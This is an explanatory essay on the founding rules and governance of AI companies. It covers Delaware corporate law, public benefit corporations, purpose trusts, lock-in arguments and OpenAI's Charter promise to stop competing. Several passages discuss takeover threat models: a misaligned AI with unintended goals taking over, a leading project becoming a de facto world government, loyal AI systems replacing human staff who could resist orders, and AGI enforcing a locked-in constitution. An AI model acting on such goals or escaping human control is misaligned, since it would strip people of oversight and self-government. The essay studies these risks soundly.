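# The founding charter and governance of the first organization to control transformative AI

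## What founding rules decide and what they are made of

An organization's founding rules are the documents that set its purpose, how it chooses its leaders, what powers they hold and how it divides its income. In most companies, only lawyers and investors read them. They matter more in artificial intelligence, because a few organizations are building systems that could change the world economy and the balance of power between states. These organizations are mostly companies today, but a government project or a coalition of states could join them. The first to control such a system will decide what to do with it under rules written earlier, probably with a smaller problem in mind.

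Events in 2026 gave a small preview of those decisions. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and gave access only to a restricted set of partners. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the company did this because it judged the model so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. In June the company added about 150 partners in over 15 countries to the original 50 or so, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) made access conditional on security requirements that the company set.

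By June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, to the general public. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, but it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the process was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts. The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

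So a few executives and directors, and for 18 days a few officials, decided who could use some of the most capable software available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said he was uncomfortable with this. When a television interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman of OpenAI, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). With a much stronger system, the same few people would also decide who gets the income from a large part of the economy.

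### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Karnofsky set out the idea in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Because readers kept taking the term to mean something far smaller, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The change in those measures after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

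The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that Karnofsky's examples, such as systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs, leave it unclear when the resulting change would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. This is a serious problem for anyone drafting a contract, because a promise that takes effect "when AI becomes transformative" needs a person or body to declare that this has happened.

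The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes what a system can do, regardless of its effect on the world. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans". A system might meet only the second definition if it were cleverer than any person but unable to do the many paid jobs that need hands. The difference has mattered financially, because OpenAI once told investors that licences to AGI would benefit its nonprofit and humanity, and not them.

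### The documents, and which of them bind

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so most of the terms used here come from Delaware law. Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the certificate must give the company's name, address, purpose and classes of stock. The purpose can be as broad as "any lawful act or activity". Founders may add almost any rule about the powers of directors and stockholders, including one that requires more than a simple majority for certain decisions.

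Bylaws cover how the company is run, such as meetings, officers and vacancies. They cannot contradict the certificate. Once a company has sold stock, its stockholders can amend the bylaws, and so can the board if the certificate allows it. Changing the certificate is harder and normally takes both a board resolution and a stockholder vote. Anyone with the right to sue over either document can do so in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes.

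Published principles have legal force only when a certificate, a contract or a settlement with a regulator incorporates them. Until then, the organization that published them can rewrite them. OpenAI's Charter, despite its name, is a statement on a website. It says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but members of the public cannot sue to enforce that duty. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman published a new set of principles for OpenAI and promised only to be transparent about when, how and why they change.

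A mission statement can change considerably, as OpenAI's annual tax filings show. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reprints the statement from each filing. The 2022 and 2023 statements refer to AI that "safely benefits humanity", while the 2024 statement omits "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argues that it will be hard to hold boards to a safety goal that their mission does not mention. He has a point, but a tax form carries less weight than the purpose clause of a certificate of incorporation, so the filings are better evidence of how OpenAI's leaders describe their aims than of their obligations.

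### Directors, duties and shares

Stockholders own a company, but the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the board of directors in charge of it. The board usually chooses the chief executive. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which means they must act in the interest of the people whose affairs they manage. The duty has two main parts. Care means informing oneself before deciding, and loyalty means keeping one's own interests out of the decision.

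The duty of care is light in practice. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. A certificate of incorporation can also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though never for disloyalty, bad faith or improper personal gain. Directors who fail to think hard enough about a dangerous product therefore risk little of their own money.

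Founders can use share classes to separate votes from claims on profit. Suppose a company issues 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 million founders' shares with ten votes each, all with the same claim on profits. The founders then own 10% of the company but cast 100 million of its 190 million votes, or about 53%. More directly, Delaware law allows a company's certificate of incorporation to give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic uses this method through a trust, which holds a special class of shares with very little financial value and the power to elect most of the board.

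The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above OpenAI's for-profit company, came out of the 2025 restructuring with 26% of the stock, but it appoints the for-profit's board. Gioino writes that the Foundation gave up 74% of its control, which wrongly treats its share of the stock as its share of control.

### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

Founders who distrust the profit motive have three other legal forms to choose from, and they can combine them.

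A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and nobody has a right to a share of its profits. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. They often choose their own successors, which shields them from investors and nearly everyone else.

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. Every two years the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted the benefit. It need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it to.

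In an ordinary trust, one person hands property to a trustee, who manages it for named beneficiaries. A purpose trust has a declared aim instead of beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, makes such a trust valid and lets its founding document appoint an enforcer. Under the Delaware Code, the enforcer may also be a fiduciary.

### Who can go to court

A duty has little effect if nobody can enforce it. The right to bring a case, which lawyers call "standing", differs sharply between the four forms.

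| Form | What the leaders must serve | Who can sue if they neglect it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The company and its stockholders | Stockholders |
| PBC | A balance of stockholders, people affected and the stated benefit | Holders of 2% of the shares; in a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less |
| Nonprofit | The charitable purpose | Usually only the state attorney general and fellow directors |
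| Purpose trust | The declared purpose | Whoever the trust document names, or an enforcer whom a court appoints |

The public appears nowhere in the right-hand column. Under PBC law, directors explicitly owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. This rule has a practical purpose. If a company's mission is to benefit humanity, eight billion people could claim to be its beneficiaries, and having to answer each of them in court would take up nearly all of the board's time. For charities, the law gives the claim to one public official, whose decision to act depends on staff, priorities and politics.

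Under the PBC threshold, a plaintiff would need about $10 billion of stock to sue an unlisted company worth $500 billion, but only $2 million if the same company listed its shares. A plaintiff who meets the threshold must still show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" their decision. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, found very little public litigation of this kind. It also reports that some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of an ordinary company who consider other interests.

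Purpose trusts raise a different problem, because giving the wrong people the power to enforce the trust can defeat its purpose. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders might well sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who approve an unsafe but profitable plan.

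The best-known attempt to enforce an AI company's mission in court ended without a ruling on the merits. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, sued, claiming that it had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) notes that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fought over charitable purpose and fiduciary duty rather than taking the dispute to Congress or the public. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory have standing to challenge its conversion, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* pointed out.

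With lawsuits this hard to bring, the power to replace leaders matters more. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, treat this power as the real meaning of accountability, and they distrust any arrangement that lets self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule investors. Their main example is Unilever's purchase of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, when Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli licensee. The decision hurt Unilever's investors through the boycotts, divestment and lawsuits that followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors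 wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. But they know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and two failures are too few to establish a rule. They also concede that an investors' right to dismiss the guardians makes them less able to protect society. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The paper does establish the narrower point that freedom from investors does not by itself make directors good at serving a mission, and that someone has to be able to correct them.

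### Five questions, and an ordinary listed company

The legal labels hide a good deal. Two PBCs can place power in quite different hands, and a state project may have no certificate at all. Five questions work for any of them:

1. Who appoints and removes the leaders?
2. Who can halt a system?
3. Who receives the proceeds?
4. Who can change the rules?
5. Who can enforce them?

Suppose an ordinary publicly traded company, with one class of stock and no special mission, has built the most capable AI in the world.

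Its stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the shares can remove them at any time, with or without a reason, unless the company divides its board into classes with staggered terms. If there are three classes, stockholders normally need a reason to remove a director early, and replacing a majority of the board takes two annual elections.

Within the company, the board and the executives it authorizes have the power to halt the system. Stockholders cannot order a halt and can only replace the directors. The board may set up a safety committee with authority over releases, but it can also dissolve that committee unless the certificate or bylaws protect it. A government with the legal authority can also halt the system, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

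The proceeds go to stockholders, including employees who own stock, as dividends when the board declares them and otherwise through the share price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits "superstakeholders", and argues that they can push an AI company toward profit harder than its outside investors do. People who lose their jobs to the system have no claim to the proceeds under the company's rules. They depend on the government to tax the gains and decide how to spend the revenue.

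Stockholders can rewrite the bylaws. Together with the board they can rewrite the certificate, including its statement of purpose. If the company has published principles about safety or the common good, management can change those on its own.

A stockholder in an ordinary company may need only a single share to sue the directors, far less than a PBC requires, but the complaint has to concern the company or its stockholders, and there is no wider mission to enforce. If the safety staff advise against a release and the board goes ahead after a careful discussion, the business judgment rule protects the directors. The same rule would protect them if they took the advice and gave up a year's revenue, though the stockholders could still vote them out.

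## The argument that the first organization's rules could last

The stockholders of an ordinary company can replace its board within a year or two, and if they keep a bad one, a competitor may overtake them. Badly written rules therefore tend to do limited damage for a limited time. Some researchers doubt that this would hold for the first organization to control transformative AI. They think its rules could shape the world for centuries, or for as long as civilization lasts. Their argument has four steps:

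1. The first organization to build AGI gains a large advantage, because its AI speeds up further research.
2. The organization's internal rules decide how it uses that advantage.
3. The same AI weakens the forces that normally undo institutions: leaders die, staff refuse orders, enforcement costs too much and rivals catch up.
4. The rules of that moment, or the people they put in charge, therefore stay in place.

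The result would be lock-in, meaning that the arrangement becomes very hard to reverse, possibly for good. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the term more exactly in *AGI and Lock-in*, where a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He points out that a definition based only on whether anyone could escape would leave out rulers who could change course but never choose to.

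### How a board could end up governing the world

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar set out the first two steps in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note they describe as closer to work in progress than to a finished paper. They list several things that could happen once somebody builds AGI. AGI might change little, because progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. A misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, might take over. Countries might coordinate an enlightened response. Or the first project might grow into a de facto world government. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the version they posted on a forum, adds that society might slowly go wrong.

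The route to world government starts when whoever builds AGI has to choose whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is a written constitution for the AI, with the project's governing board as the final authority when the text is unclear or needs changing. If an intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves AI so fast that it soon far exceeds human ability, the board would command systems that might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed or sabotage competing projects. The board could still hand power back by publishing the model or giving it to elected leaders, but only if it chose to. The board's rules, such as who breaks a tie, could then determine outcomes in world politics.

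MacAskill and Hadshar give no probability for this outcome. They consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely and say nobody can rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated in one project. They think a private company is the least likely developer to reach this position, because its government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A state project faces fewer limits, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A coalition of states would be even harder to check, since it could include the whole chip supply chain. Their conclusion is therefore weakest for companies, which currently lead the field.

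### A four-month lead, with and without faster research

The argument depends largely on whether a small lead can become a large one. Suppose laboratory A is four months ahead of laboratory B, and research is measured in months of work at today's pace.

If AI does not speed up research, B reaches A's present position in four months. By then A has done another four months of work, so the gap is still four months.

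Now suppose that A builds an AI that makes its research ten times faster, and keeps that AI to itself. B needs four months to build the same thing. In that time A does 40 months' worth of research at the old pace, so B is 40 months of work behind when its own research speeds up. B can then cover that distance in four months, but A keeps advancing too. A's lead is the same as before in calendar time but ten times larger in discoveries.

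If A sells or leaks the AI immediately, both laboratories speed up at the same time. B is still four months of work behind A, but it can now do that work in about 12 days.

| Case | Work separating A and B | Time B needs to reach A's current position |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 4 months | 4 months |
| A accelerates first and B follows | 40 months | 4 months |
| Both accelerate together | 4 months | About 12 days |

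The distinction between a lead in ideas and a lead in time comes from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who drew it when correcting his own earlier argument. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that even a fairly gradual transition could give one project enough of a lead to dominate the world. He withdrew a central step of that argument in his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused the two kinds of lead. He compares the projects to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public work, its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

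He still accepts another part of the argument, which gives a rough test of how large a lead has to be. He finds it plausible that a 30-year lead was enough for dominance during and after the industrial revolution, and that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. By that standard, 40 months of extra research is only about a ninth of what A would need. A four-month lead would amount to 30 years of ordinary progress only if AI made research about 90 times faster. The 30-year figure is a conjecture from history, so the exact number is uncertain, but the comparison shows how much the argument depends on how far AI speeds up research.

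### Rivals close behind

Current leads are short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The American laboratories keep overtaking one another. Globaia, which presents Epoch's data, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the top score has passed from one laboratory to another, or roughly once every three or four months.

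These figures are strong evidence against assuming that today's leader will stay ahead, though weaker if the leader keeps its best system private. So far laboratories have mostly sold access to their strongest models, and competitors have learned from them. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026 showed that a company may limit access instead. A laboratory that used its best AI mainly for its own research would be harder to copy and measure.

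A lead could also grow through the economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that once AI can do all kinds of work, output can buy more AI workers, who produce more output. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy. The essay models this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. Take two isolated economies, one twice as large as the other. By the time the larger has grown fivefold, the smaller has grown by only two-thirds, and the ratio between them has risen from two to six. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would have stayed at two.

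Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could trade together and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need to begin with more than half of world output. Even then, it would have to stop others from copying its technology, which is the least certain part of the essay's argument. American AI companies, for example, would want to sell advice to German factories, and the new machines built with that advice would be in Germany. Preventing such sales would take a large government effort and reduce the country's income in the short run.

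### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organizations than on the technology itself. Hospitals, courts and factories have to change how they work before a better model makes much difference. If this is right, competitors and governments will have years to respond to the leading organization.

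Some economic estimates also fall far short of explosive growth. RAND, a policy research organization, modelled 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could raise annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to ordinary growth of 2% a year, that would double output about every 12 years. This would be an extraordinary boom, but much too slow for one organization to leave everyone else behind in a few months.

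One reply is that a laboratory can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, largely through better software, while governments and most industries still make fairly limited use of AI. One company would then gain the lead before the rest of the economy had adjusted.

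A company would probably struggle to turn that lead into control of the physical world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Forethought calculates that a company that had somehow acquired $1 trillion of it, and had nine months before competitors caught up, would have to double its holdings every month to pass the rest of the world. With a four-month lead, it would have to double them every two weeks. The author first estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, which would turn $1 trillion into $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible after a software-driven explosion, but still thought a company was unlikely to pass the rest of the world. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against a company dominating the economy than against it gaining a large research lead.

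### Governments that can overrule a company

Anthropic's response to the US government's order of June 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea of a company escaping state control. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the government to step in if a private project nears AGI, and they worry that the result would be a hastily assembled state project. In that case, the rules that last might be the government's, and a few officials could use the project to seize power.

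Kokotajlo replies that a company could take over its government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism that advanced AI makes more effective. Forethought adds that a company could make officials depend on its services and then warn them that any disruption would damage the economy. Both scenarios are possible but speculative, whereas the June order was a real test, and the company obeyed. A government that took over a model the company had already trained might also inherit more of the company's choices than it realized.

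### What normally undoes institutions

MacAskill argues that an organization with a decisive lead could make its rules last. The rules of every empire have decayed, which suggests that this organization's would too, but he attributes the decay to people having always lacked the technology to stop it. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball while the wheel spins, but it always settles.

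The first obstacle to lasting rules is that leaders die and their successors have ideas of their own. But a digital mind would not age, and medicine developed with AI might greatly lengthen human lives. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. A founder who holds most of a company's votes might never retire.

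Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. Staff who object to an order can leak it, delay it or resign. An organization that replaces them with AI systems loyal to its leaders removes that check, whatever oversight its bylaws require.

Enforcement is normally expensive and unreliable, because officials reinterpret old rules or ignore them. MacAskill, following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a dominant power could avoid this by training an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The power would build every military and police system to obey that constitution, and would keep copies of the AGI in several places. As newer systems learned and changed, it would reload the original AGI to check that they had kept to their purpose, which MacAskill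 compares to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

The remaining threat to the rules is rivals. A single dominant power would have none, and several powers could keep their positions indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that even a power that ruled Earth would meet competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. If so, the rules might not last forever, but people could still live under them until then.

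A more immediate weakness of the enforcement scheme is its assumption that developers can give an AI exactly the goals they want and can check that it has them. If they cannot, the AI's unintended goals may last instead of the organization's rules. Storing a copy of the original AGI preserves its judgment, but the copy has no information about events after its training. Someone has to explain the new situation to it, and can influence its answer through that explanation.

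### Four ways for rules to persist

Written rules that nobody can amend are the most literal form of lock-in, and at present the hardest to achieve. A company's certificate of incorporation can require a very large majority to amend it, but courts and legislatures can override it. Only an organization strong enough to ignore them could make its rules permanent, probably with an enforcement system like the one described above.

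Values can persist without a written charter. Developers choose which requests their models refuse, whose instructions they follow and how they weigh competing interests. If those models then help to train their successors, these choices may persist long after the original staff have left. MacAskill expects most future minds to be designed AIs, so a prevailing moral view could become permanent because designers keep reproducing it. A new owner could retrain the models, but might see no reason to if it relied on their advice.

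Wealth can last with even less deliberate planning. If an organization's rules send enormous profits to a small group of stockholders, property law protects the money and the stockholders can spend it on politics. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Early wealth could also buy access to space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so an organization that used a temporary lead to claim much of the rest could remain the richest even after others copied its technology.

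Precedent is the only route that does not require dominance. The first organization has to decide questions such as who gets access and who shares the income, and later organizations may copy its answers because they are familiar. The liberal values in the US Constitution have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. Wording chosen for a small problem can also end up covering a large one. The Outer Space Treaty refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which seems to treat the other bodies as an afterthought, although those in the solar system alone hold vastly more resources than the Moon. Rules that last through precedent are also the easiest to change, since another organization can decline to follow them.

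### Rules rewritten before they matter

This argument assumes that the rules will survive until the organization has transformative AI, and the record so far is poor. OpenAI has repeatedly reworded its mission, and it restructured the whole company in 2025. Investors, lawsuits and new leaders can change a great deal before AGI arrives, so a purpose clause drafted today may no longer exist when it would matter most.

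Even if the organization's rules survive unchanged, they may not constrain anyone. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a chief executive in control of AGI could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them.

These objections seriously weaken the second step, at least for statements of purpose, but they weaken it less for rules about power. The existing rules on appointments and amendments largely determine who carries out each rewrite. A chief executive who ignores the board holds the job because an earlier board appointed them. The early rules can therefore influence the outcome even after every sentence has changed.

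MacAskill gives another reason why early arrangements could matter, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders do not need permanent control at the start, because they may use ten years of security to gain another 20, and then use those to gain 40 more. By the same reasoning, an organization's rules in the years just before a large acceleration probably matter more than those on its first day.

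### Rules that expire

If permanent rules are dangerous, founders could write temporary ones. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless reauthorized. Thomas Jefferson had told James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive agreements after five years and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

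The main argument against an AGI project locking in its rules is that nobody knows how to design a world government or what rights to give AIs, and people may make better decisions later with the help of advanced AI. There is also a moral argument. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and opposes letting any corporation, government or nation do the same today.

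A fixed number of years may be the wrong measure, however. If AI makes research ten times faster, a 20-year rule would cover 200 years' worth of discoveries at the old pace. Forethought suggests a rule could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. This would follow the pace of change more closely, but the organization that owns the computers might also be the one measuring how much they are used.

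Letting rules expire can also do harm. Leaders can use an interim period to ensure they win the renewal, and a safeguard may lapse just when they most want it gone. MacAskill acknowledges that people who believe in liberal democracy may find it reckless to leave fascism possible. Hanson notes that MacAskill's plan for keeping values open requires a central power strong enough to stop change for a while. Such a power could be very hard to dismantle.

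A sensible compromise would be to let grants of power expire but make limits on power permanent. For example, a board's authority over AGI might end after five years, while a rule that the chief executive must always be removable stayed in force. Somebody outside the organization would have to approve any renewal, because a board that could extend its own authority could keep it indefinitely.

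## The OpenAI Charter and its promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research organization. The Charter has fewer than 500 words and includes a promise that would be unusual for most companies. OpenAI commits to stop competing with a careful rival, and to help it, if that rival gets close to building AGI first.

The Charter was published as a web page, but it once had some legal force. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the operating agreement of OpenAI's former for-profit company gave the mission and the Charter's principles precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". Since that company became a public benefit corporation in the 2025 restructuring, the Charter's legal standing has depended mainly on what OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

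### The principles, applied to an organization with AGI

The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI states there that it intends to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach that outcome.

The Charter's section on broadly distributed benefits commits OpenAI to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Selling one army exclusive access to AGI would almost certainly break this commitment. But a company could claim to comply by selling access to everyone at the same price, or by handing the system to a single elected government. The Charter doesn't specify how much of the income people outside the company should receive, or how to judge when concentration of power becomes undue.

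Under the same heading, the Charter states that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Taken literally, this would require directors with AGI to put everyone alive ahead of their stockholders. But people's interests conflict. A quick release might cure patients this year and put millions of others out of work, and a duty to all of them does not settle whom the board should favour. OpenAI also promises to minimize, but not eliminate, conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. As for enforcement, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, who is elected by Delaware voters, represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

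On technical leadership, OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence AGI's effect on society. For an organization that already had AGI, this comes close to permission to keep advancing those capabilities, and the Charter does not specify how large a lead would be enough.

The commitment to cooperate is easier to meet than it sounds. OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods, which in 2018 included publishing most of its research. It also warned that safety and security concerns would reduce publication and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. A laboratory could keep its AGI secret and still comply if it released some safety papers.

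In the Charter's principle on long-term safety, OpenAI commits to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to encourage the rest of the field to adopt it. The Charter sets no standard for "safe" and names nobody to certify a system. The rest of the principle is the commitment to stop competing with another project and assist it.

### The conditions of the promise

OpenAI says it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If the closest pursuer drops out, the leader can spend more months on testing. This works best when there are only two competitors. If a third is close behind, the leader still has a reason to rush, and OpenAI's help may only speed it up. If the promise worked, it would also leave one project without a serious rival, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's commitment against concentrating power.

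To qualify for OpenAI's help, a rival project has to be both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and it has to be nearing AGI ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI does not say whose values the project must share. Presumably it means the values in its own mission, but a laboratory might accept that mission and still disagree with OpenAI about military contracts. "Safety-conscious" could describe any project with a well-staffed safety team, or only one whose safeguards have passed outside testing. The "project" could be run by a company, a university or a government, including a foreign one.

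OpenAI writes that a typical trigger for the promise "might be" a rival project having a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. This is an example, so OpenAI could choose a different threshold. It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements" and does not say who would judge whether the condition is met. In practice, its own leaders would decide whether to give up their company's prospects.

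### A rival with a 60% chance

Suppose OpenAI's forecasters all give a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 55% chance. The rival seems to meet the example trigger. But the promise applies to a project that gets close "before we do", and it is less clear that the rival has gotten close before OpenAI.

Assume that the two chances are independent and that, if both laboratories succeed, each is equally likely to be first. The chance that the rival builds AGI first within the two years is then

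(0.60 × 0.45) + ½ (0.60 × 0.55) = 0.435

or about 44%. OpenAI's chance of being first is about 39%, and there is an 18% chance that neither succeeds in time. If "success" means building AGI, the rival has passed the threshold. If it means building AGI before OpenAI, the rival has not. Under the first reading, a rival that had made the same promise would have to treat OpenAI's 55% as a trigger too, and each laboratory would have to stop and help the other.

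Suppose the directors settle on the first reading. The rival publishes thorough safety tests but also sells to the military, and half the board thinks the military sales disqualify it. The Charter has no procedure for resolving the disagreement. If the board does decide to stop competing and help, the rival might refuse the help, or accept it and dismiss its safety team six months later. OpenAI has not said whether it could then start competing again. The two laboratories would have to hurriedly negotiate an agreement that covers all of this.

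### What helping would involve

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, give the most detailed analysis of how a company could carry out the promise. They say a company could join the leader's work through joint research, a joint venture or a merger. It could instead act alone by slowing its own development or moving its researchers to safety work.

Joint work could break the European Union's ban on agreements that restrict competition. The ban also applies to American companies whose business affects Europe, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Under the rules in force in 2021, a joint research agreement could qualify for an exemption if it left effective competition in innovation. If the new AI improved on existing technology, the partners' combined share of the existing market also had to be no more than 25%, which two leading laboratories might well exceed.

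Even the promise could cause legal trouble if competitors made matching ones, because regulators can treat a series of public announcements as an agreement. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to urge competitors to copy it. They also recommend that cooperation start early, leave enough competitors in the market and favour a shift to safety research over a shutdown. This is sound legal advice, but it discourages both widespread adoption and a full merger, the two steps that would do most to end a race. An article in Lawfare points out that American laboratories similarly fear their own antitrust authorities.

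A merger would now also need the OpenAI Foundation's consent. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control. The memorandum also bars directors of the for-profit company from considering stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. There is a good argument that this rule covers the promise to stop competing, since the promise appears under the Charter's safety heading. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who monitor the restructuring.

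### Microsoft's veto and the race for a chatbot

The promise was first seriously tested in 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, ranked keeping the promise first on a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. The New Yorker reported this in April 2026, in a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*. By the same account, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

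Amodei now runs a competitor, and his notes are one side of a bitter dispute. A veto over mergers would also have left OpenAI free to slow down or move its staff into safety research. But it let an investor block the most complete form of assistance only a year after OpenAI published the promise. Tech Brew, summarizing the same investigation, adds that insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour.

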